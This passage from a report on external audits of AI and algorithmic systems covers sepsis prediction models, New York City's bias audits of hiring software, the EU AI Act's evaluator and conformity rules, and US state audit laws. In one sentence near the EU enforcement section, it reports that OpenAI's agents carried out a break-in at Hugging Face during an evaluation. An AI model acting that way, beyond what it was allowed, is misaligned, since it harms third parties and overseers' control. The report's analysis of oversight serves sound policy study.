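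*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or test a medical prediction model. Researchers should define the outcome and explain why they chose it, justify the sample size, name their performance measures, and describe how the test data differ from the data used to build the model. Developers should also explain how they chose any threshold. Researchers should say where readers can find the study's protocol, the plan written beforehand, or state that they didn't prepare one. A study without a protocol can therefore still follow TRIPOD+AI if it reports that fact.

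TRIPOD+AI covers reporting, so a badly designed study can comply with it by describing its faults. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) offers a tool for judging whether to trust the results. It has 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how researchers tested it, covering the patients and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. One concern is whether the predictors would be available when clinicians are meant to use the model, according to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that applied the tool.

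In *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, reviewers rated a study's risk of bias as high in any area where they answered even one question "no" or "probably no". They rated the overall risk as low only if it was low in all four areas.

Neither guideline sets a pass mark for the model. A study with a low risk of bias can show convincingly that a model is poor. Calling a model "validated" just because someone has tested it is therefore misleading, and Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) reject the word in the title of their paper, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. Each hospital has to decide how many false alarms it will accept for each case it catches. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a positive predictive value of 60% might be a reasonable balance, which is far higher than any of the sepsis studies found at the thresholds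 they used.

### The second version

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of using a single formula, and it was trained using the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Each hospital can also train it further on its own records. A 2025 study in the emergency department of a hospital serving many poorer patients found an AUC of 0.90 for the new version and 0.77 for the old one.

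The largest comparison so far is by Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems after each had switched to the new version, while the old version kept producing scores in the background. At each site they set the threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

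| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and between 7% and 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. But the thresholds in the table vary widely. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many of the patients it caught with a threshold of 14.

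Excluding some cases also makes the results look better. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour in hospital if a blood count isn't yet available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis during that time. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the rest, or only about 42% of all sepsis cases.

Results also depend on whether researchers evaluate a model by patient or by individual score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises most studies for not validating these constantly updated models comprehensively. Many judge each patient only by the highest score, but Wong and colleagues also judged individual scores. By that measure, staff would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing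 repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce interruptions but wouldn't make the alerts more accurate.

The new version seems to depend less on what clinicians already suspect. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The evidence from Mass General Brigham is more mixed. Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis, but in their results the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test was ordered. Doctors often order this blood test when they suspect sepsis.

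Dutta and colleagues trained the model on patients from early 2023 and tested it on different patients from 2024, but both groups came from the same hospitals. The four health systems in the larger study had also trained their own copies. The results therefore apply to new patients at those hospitals, and a hospital elsewhere would need to test its own copy. Wong and colleagues recommend such testing and say they can't tell how well the model works without local training.

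None of this shows that the alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggested a benefit from Epic's model, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts. But that study identified cases from billing codes. Staff looking harder for sepsis may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if treatment had not improved.

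Hospitals have been slow to replace the first version. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals in total, were using the second version, while more than 100 were still using the first.

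## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain hiring software audited for bias every year and to publish the results. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

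### Which employers and tools the law covers

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, in the city. Screening includes the early stages of hiring, so the law can cover software that only picks people to interview. It does not cover software that searches for people to invite to apply, because it defines a candidate as someone who has already applied for a particular job.

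Under City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), an automated employment decision tool must use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a simple output such as a score, ranking or recommendation. It must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

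Suppose two employers use the same program to score CVs. When deciding whom to interview, the first gives the score half the weight, and gives a recruiter's opinion and a written test a quarter each. The second weights all three equally. Only the first employer needs an audit, although a low score could keep an applicant from getting an interview at either.

The legal duty falls on the employer, even though a software company usually built the tool. As Wright and colleagues explain, the city can regulate employers within its borders but not developers based elsewhere. A software company can arrange one audit for many customers, but each customer must make sure the audit is valid for its own use.

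### What the auditor calculates

For software that selects people, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software advances 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the selection rates are 40% and 28%. The impact ratio is 1 for men and 28 ÷ 40, or 0.70, for women.

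The auditor makes this comparison by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, because a group's overall ratio can be reasonable even when the ratio for a subgroup is poor. The City of New York illustrates its rules with an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In the example, women as a whole have an impact ratio of 0.82, but Asian women have a ratio of 0.33.

For software that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss disparities at the employer's actual cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, women are interviewed at a quarter of the rate of men. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, also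 criticise the required measures for failing to represent how employers use these tools.

The auditor must normally use records of the tool's actual use, which may come from several employers. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on pooled records only if it contributed its own. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, but the published summary must explain why and describe where the test data came from.

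The required calculations leave out age and disability. In 2023, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) settled its first algorithmic hiring case, which involved software that automatically rejected older applicants. An employer could use software like that and still publish excellent impact ratios.

### Who may audit, and what the employer must publish

The rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit's scope. They disqualify anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor also can't be employed by, or have a significant financial interest in, the tool's developer, its distributor or an employer that uses it.

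These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts, but the employer or software company can still choose the auditor, pay the fee and decide whether to hire the same firm next year. The audits therefore fall short of independent assurance in the strict sense. The rules also don't require auditors to be accredited. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) says the rules largely leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

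Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website. The summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates, and the impact ratios. It must also include the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer doesn't have to publish the full audit report.

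Local Law 144 requires employers to give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using hiring software covered by the law. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

### A published number with no pass mark

Local Law 144 requires employers that use a covered hiring tool to publish its impact ratios, but it sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio as low as 0.30 has complied, and a ratio as high as 0.95 does not exempt an employer from publishing.

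Under the four-fifths rule in federal employment guidance, quoted by Gerchick and colleagues, federal agencies will generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women in the example above, with a ratio of 0.70, fall below that line. The EEOC has called the benchmark "merely a rule of thumb", so a ratio of 0.79 or 0.81 doesn't settle whether there was discrimination.

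Small group sizes are one reason to treat impact ratios with caution. In another of the city's hypothetical examples, the software selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.789. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to about 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, although the summary must still give the group's size and selection rate. This avoids some meaningless ratios, but it often means that no ratio is reported for Indigenous applicants.

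The federal benchmark also gives employers a reason not to publish, because a low ratio on a company's own website could help a federal investigator or a rejected applicant build a case. The city's penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination suit could cost much more. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post the audits.

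### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs. The students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Eleven employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

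The other 373 employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used hiring algorithms, and others may have given the output too little weight for the law to apply. Some may have posted an audit where the students didn't find it. But an employer could also have wrongly decided that the law didn't apply, or commissioned an audit and hidden the result. The public can't distinguish these cases, so it can count the employers that complied but can't tell how many were required to. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance."

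Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, emailed employers to check the findings, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and two supplied audits. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of warehouse or restaurant staff, for example. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. Neither limitation affects the main finding, that people can infer very little from a missing audit.

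### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. Three auditing firms produced more than half of the reports.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This can be consistent with Wright and colleagues' finding that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, because the first figure counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. An audit that reports every required group has 23 ratios, so if 3% of all ratios were low and they were scattered at random, about half of such audits would contain at least one. The later study also covered many more audits.

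Missing data on applicants' sex and race makes the ratios less reliable. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked this information for some applicants, and in several, unknown applicants far outnumbered known ones. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.90, and rejects another 50 people whose sex is unknown. If all 50 were women, the true ratio would be 0.60. When Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of worst-case assumption for each group, 70% of the ratios they could check might have been below 0.8. They accept that this assumption is unrealistic, and when they assumed instead that the unknown applicants were distributed like the known ones, the figure was 28%.

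About 16% of the reports used test data, and some of these audits used scores from a random-number generator. Such an audit can't show how the real software treats anyone. When an audit pools data from several employers, readers usually can't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit. One employer may interview everyone who scores above 50 and another only those above 90, and the pooled figures may describe neither.

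Some auditors and software companies nevertheless drew broad conclusions. One auditor reported that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm reported that a tool had "failed".

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

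The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested 311, the city's helpline, by calling with complaints about hiring tools. Operators misrouted 75% of the calls, which never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even if operators had routed every call correctly, the city might not have received many complaints, because applicants rarely know how much weight an employer gave to a score.

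The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality, auditor independence and the public posting of results. The department had a formal workbook for these reviews and could ask the city's technology office for help, but it had made little use of either.

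The 17 were potential violations, and the Comptroller didn't establish that each one broke the law. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so checking them could reveal bad audits but not employers without a required audit. The review therefore provides little evidence about the larger group in the Cornell study.

### The city's reply and the changes in 2026

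The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The point about resources is reasonable for an agency that enforces many other laws. The lack of evidence is much less reassuring, because most of the test complaints were misrouted and the department had missed most of the problems the Comptroller's staff found.

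It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

Employers have a fair complaint about the law's uncertain scope. DLA Piper says whether a tool is covered is "highly fact-specific" and advises employers to list all their hiring software and examine how they use each output. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, warn them that little visible enforcement doesn't mean low risk. Lawyers who sell compliance advice have a financial interest in giving this warning, as do Timko and Schmidt, whose firm carries out these audits. Employers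 can also point out that no law makes them publish similar figures for human recruiters, so an applicant who sees a ratio of 0.85 can't tell whether a person would have been fairer.

Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became the department's commissioner early in 2026, after it had replied to the Comptroller. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget, staff and technical capacity, and that algorithmic decision-making is among Levine's early priorities. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees.

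More staff could answer complaints and check audits properly, but they would still have to find out how each employer weighs a score before deciding whether that employer needed an audit. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. They also want employers to file audits in a common format in one public repository. Under that definition, both employers in the CV example would need an audit, and a missing audit would be much stronger evidence of a violation.

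## External evaluation and conformity assessment in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, will let makers of certain hiring software assess it themselves, although New York City requires an outside auditor to test the same software for bias. In other cases, the Act relies on outside reviewers under two separate sets of rules. The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. The rules for high-risk AI systems, which include hiring software and AI in medical devices, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

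### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

Among developers of general-purpose models, those whose models pose "systemic risk" have the strictest duties. These are roughly the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could do serious harm across the EU. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to meet those duties, but developers may show compliance in other ways, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). According to the recitals (explanatory opening paragraphs) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory complies with the law.

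The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test a model, in addition to testing it themselves. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The external testing requirement applies to each risk separately, so a company might need outside testers for cyberattacks but be exempt for manipulation.

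Evaluators count as independent if they don't depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and the company doesn't control their conclusions. They can still accept a fee. The company chooses the evaluator, and the appendix on external evaluation doesn't give the evaluator a right to publish. These rules are tougher than New York's but don't amount to independent assurance in the strict sense.

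The Code also requires less external review than METR carried out for Anthropic. An external evaluator has to test the model, but doesn't have to judge the company's argument that the risk is acceptable. The company decides that itself, using criteria from its own safety framework, and sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules. Signatories need outside validation of their information security only if their own expertise is inadequate.

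### Access and time

Signatories must give external evaluators the same kinds of access, information and resources as their internal testing teams. Where appropriate, this includes access to a model's internal activity, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also get the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results, along with enough computing power and engineering help to rerun tests that fail. A signatory can't store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's replies without the evaluators' express permission, which makes it harder for the company to train its model on their questions.

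The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable period for most tests, not as a fixed minimum, and it qualifies most of its other access terms with "as appropriate". Charnock and colleagues criticise the Code for not specifying what this means in practice, and they designed their three Access Levels partly to supply that detail. Without something like those levels, a company that offers only black-box access can argue that nothing more was appropriate for the risk in question.

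### Two exceptions

A signatory to the Code doesn't need an external evaluator for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes this exception as covering a model "already proven comparably safe", but the Code's wording is looser.

The company first needs a safe reference model. This can be a model that was on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025. Otherwise, the company must have completed the full risk assessment for the model and judged its risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have received the Model Report, though it doesn't have to approve it. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

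The company then compares the new model with the reference model. The new model must not create any materially different way for the harm to happen. It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. It must also have no known change in its design, abilities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

Suppose a developer releases a cheaper version of its chatbot model that scores 41% on a set of cyberattack tasks, compared with 43% for the original. If the cheaper version meets the other conditions, the developer can skip outside testing for cyberattack risk. A new flagship model that scores 60% would not qualify. The exception is therefore sensible for minor releases, and shouldn't let companies avoid testing a model that is much more capable than the last. Its weakness is that outsiders may never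 have tested the original model either.

The second exception lets a signatory go ahead without outside testing if it looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. It must start the search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If the search fails, the signatory must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

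The Code doesn't specify how much difference that uncertainty should make. The company also judges who is qualified. Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, proper information security and a willingness to protect confidential information. Few organisations meet all of these requirements for a risk such as biological weapons. A company could fail to find an evaluator in time despite acting in good faith, or because it offered terms no good evaluator would accept. The AI Office would have to look at the correspondence to tell which had happened.

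### Who signed, and what they have reported

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went further than the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to show its compliance in another way.

Signatories send their full Model Reports to the AI Office, but the public may see only summaries. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes the requirement to publish these summaries, with "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment and safeguards, because some companies had previously published no safety framework. But a high-level summary may not reveal how much time evaluators had, what the company refused to give them or how it justified an exception.

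Companies' publications about individual models are not very encouraging. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, after it had signed the Code and the duties had begun, but it gave outside evaluators less than a week with the model, as Charnock and colleagues noted. That isn't necessarily a breach, because 20 business days is only an example and the AI Office could not yet enforce the rules. But it suggests that signing the Code didn't immediately change how companies scheduled their releases. The embedded assessments that began at OpenAI in late 2026 last longer, but the Code doesn't require them.

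### What the AI Office can enforce

The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request access to models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

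Under the version of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. This would come closer to independent assurance than anything in the Code, because the developer would not choose the experts and could not turn them away. METR, by contrast, works at Anthropic by invitation.

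Since August 2026, the AI Office has also supervised many AI systems made by the developer of the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. For these systems, the AI Office can enter business premises, copy records and ask staff for explanations. But the premises must be in the EU, and most frontier developers do their main work in the United States.

Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) said the new powers made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. The unit that would use them had 36 people. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, so the unit could manage about 14 studies of that size at once if it did nothing else.

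*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The AI Office had held its enforcement powers for only two months, which is little time to complete an investigation. Uuk also describes a more worrying gap in the law. The Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the AI Office could act on the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an evaluation. Apollo's main argument for embedded evaluators was that serious harm can arise before release.

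### High-risk systems: who does the assessment

The rules for high-risk systems work more like ordinary product safety law. Before selling a system, the maker must show that it meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The Act treats a system as high-risk if its use is on a list that includes hiring, education and biometric identification. A system is also high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, and that product needs a third-party conformity assessment.

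| Example | Who assesses it | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants' CVs | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Face recognition that identifies people at a distance | The maker, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Sepsis-warning software sold as a medical device | Usually a notified body, as part of the medical-device assessment | 2 August 2028 |

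The maker of the CV software would check its quality-management system and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirm that its design process and monitoring plans match the documentation. It would then sign a declaration of conformity and put the CE mark on the product. No outsider has to see any of this before the first sale, though authorities can ask for the documents later. Of the listed uses, most follow this procedure, and only biometric systems may need a notified body.

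A notified body can investigate much further. For the sepsis software, it would assess the maker's quality system and documentation, and could examine the data used to train and test the model. It could require the maker to do more tests, and run its own if the maker's were unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it could get access to the trained model and its parameters. A competent notified body could therefore check how well the software performs before doctors suspect sepsis. Checking this exposed the weakness in the first version of Epic's model.

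Makers normally choose their notified body and pay its fees, so notified bodies face some of the same commercial pressure as New York's auditors. Unlike those auditors, notified bodies must satisfy a national authority that they are competent and independent. Under the European Union regulation of July 2026, if a system supervised by the AI Office needs third-party assessment, the Commission instead picks the notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf, and the maker pays. This applies to few systems, because the AI Office doesn't supervise AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

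### Standards, then notified bodies, then assessments

The Act's requirements are general. For instance, a system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act doesn't define how accurate CV-ranking software should be or how to measure its accuracy. Harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, are meant to supply that detail. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a maker that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

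The standards organisations were asked to deliver the AI standards by April 2025, but were still working on them when the Commission, which had requested them, proposed a delay that November. A maker that assesses its own product can proceed without standards, at the risk that an authority later disagrees with its interpretation. The consequences are greater for makers of face recognition systems, who can't use self-assessment without harmonised standards to apply and have to find a notified body. Late standards increase the demand for notified bodies and leave them with less to assess against, so two competent bodies might reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

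Each notified body must be designated under the Act by a national authority, which checks the applicant's competence and independence and notifies the Commission and the other member states. The member state must name this authority before it can designate any bodies. The deadline for doing so was 2 August 2025, and the study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week earlier.

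A body is designated to assess only particular kinds of AI, which are described by codes that became law in July 2026. A body with a good record of assessing medical scanners would still need the code for remote biometric identification, and probably one for systems that process images and video, before it could assess face recognition.

The number of notified bodies designated for the Act was probably at or near zero in mid-2026. In May, Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that designation could start only after further EU and national legislation, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave about a year and a half to designate the bodies and then assess every AI medical device that needed it before August 2028. Team-NB had already warned that a shortage could "massively hinder" regulation (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). Its members have an interest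 in avoiding a second round of approval, but they also have relevant experience. The EU had to extend the deadlines in its medical-device law partly because there weren't enough notified bodies to assess every product in time.

The July regulation is meant to ease the shortage. Bodies already designated for products such as medical devices can assess the AI in those products if a national authority has checked certain aspects of their competence and independence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to a recital, this temporary power lasts 18 months from July 2026, so it would expire about six months before the duties for these products begin. It is unclear what happens in August 2028 to a body that applied on time and is still waiting, because the main text sets a deadline for the application but not for the decision.

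### The Digital Omnibus

The regulation is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. When the European Commission proposed the change, it cited missing standards and delays in designating national authorities and assessment bodies. It warned that these problems would raise costs for businesses and public authorities. The final law gives similar reasons. Uuk cites reporting by *The New York Times* that fears about Europe's competitiveness had also slowed the Act.

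The Commission first proposed that the duties begin some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with a final deadline in case they were not. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. For listed uses such as hiring, the duties moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. For AI in regulated products, they moved by a year to 2 August 2028. The law was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cooley. That was less than a week before the first duties would have begun.

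The case for postponement is strongest for products that need assessment by a notified body. If the law bans the sale of a device without an assessment and no one is authorised to carry one out, even a safe device can't be sold. A hospital might have to wait for useful software because a government hasn't set up the necessary office. Rushing the designations could be worse, since buyers would trust certificates from unprepared reviewers without good reason.

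Companies that assess themselves also had a reasonable complaint, because they would have had to spend money interpreting vague requirements and then perhaps redo the work once the standards appeared. Small companies would have found this hardest. Authorities in different countries might also have interpreted the same requirement differently.

Most of the listed uses don't need a notified body, so the shortage of these bodies is a poor reason for delaying the duties that apply to those uses. A maker of hiring software can keep records, test for bias and arrange human oversight without a harmonised standard. The Act also lets the Commission issue common specifications as a substitute when standards are late, but the Commission had not prepared those in time either. Job applicants in the EU now have to wait until the end of 2027 for protections that were due in August 2026.

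The delay also lets more systems avoid assessment. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their makers significantly change the design. Under the Omnibus, selling a single unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that first sells its CV-ranking software in November 2027 can keep selling it without an assessment as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

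The effect of these exemptions depends on what counts as a significant change. Software companies update their products constantly, so most exemptions will be short if retraining a model counts, but some systems could stay exempt for years if it doesn't. The European Commission has planned guidelines on substantial modification and on how assessment bodies are designated.

The fixed dates give companies certainty and put pressure on everyone to finish the preparations. The duties will also start on those dates even if the standards are late again. In that case, makers of face recognition systems will have to find a notified body in December 2027, whether or not any member state has designated one for that work.

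## Audits promised in American state laws and the White House accord

The United States has set dates for auditing frontier developers before settling who is qualified to audit them, a problem similar to the EU's with notified bodies. Illinois, California and Virginia passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, and in September six companies signed an accord with the White House promising to bring in outside auditors. Only the Illinois law requires any developer to be audited. California's two laws regulate auditors, Virginia's commissions a study, and the accord is voluntary.

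### What California's SB 53 already required

The state laws build on California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which passed in 2025. The act requires large frontier developers to write a safety framework, publish it on their websites and comply with it. The framework must explain, for instance, how the developer draws on national and international standards. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reports that laws of this type also commonly require risk assessments, transparency reports and incident reports.

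*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while giving government bodies some power to check. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, so readers of a published framework can learn what the company promised but won't get an auditor's finding on whether the company did it.

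### Illinois: an annual audit from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow SB 53 and a similar law in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But the Illinois law goes further than either by requiring developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

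The audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). That should cover the best-known companies, but a start-up could build an unusually capable model and not need an audit until it had earned that much.

The auditor will check whether the developer complied with its own safety framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a synopsis of the bill, lists what a framework has to address: how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations, and the risks of using frontier models inside the company. It is good that the list includes internal use. But the list only names topics, and the developer seems to have a lot of freedom over what to promise on each.

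A developer could get a cleaner audit report by promising less. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to test whether new models can help with cyberattacks before releasing them. An auditor can confirm that from a few records. A second developer promises not to release any model that completes more than 5 of 50 attack tasks unless its filters block 99% of requests for such help. Its auditor has to examine the test results, the filters and the release decision, and is much more likely to find a fault.

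An audit like this therefore gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. But they have to publish the frameworks, so outsiders could notice if a promise disappeared in the annual update.

A clean report also wouldn't establish that a developer's models are safe. An Illinois auditor will check whether the developer did what it said it would do, whereas METR's review of Anthropic's risk reports assessed whether the company's argument about risk was sound.

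How much the auditor can discover will depend on access. LegiScan's synopsis lists access among the subjects the Act regulates but doesn't give the terms. An auditor who sees only documents the company selected could offer little more than AAL-1 assurance.

According to a summary of the Act by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, the auditor must be qualified and have no financial interest in the developer. That presumably rules out owning shares but not accepting a fee, since the developer hires the auditor. Carahsoft also says the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

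A missing report should be easier to spot than it is under New York City's hiring law, where an employer's duty depends on how much weight it gives to a score. Few companies train frontier models and earn more than $500 million a year, so it will be easy to notice if one of them publishes nothing.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, whereas the EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For the smallest company that must be audited, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. It is also about the minimum that Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost. A developer could afford to skip the audit at least once, so compliance depends heavily on companies not wanting a public finding that they broke the law.

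Most of the other duties begin on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits. According to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They will also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models. The first auditors should then have a year of records to compare with each framework.

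### California: a registry and a mark of competence

California's two new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, took their final form on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 controls who may sell AI audits, and SB 813 lets the state recognise some auditors as especially competent.

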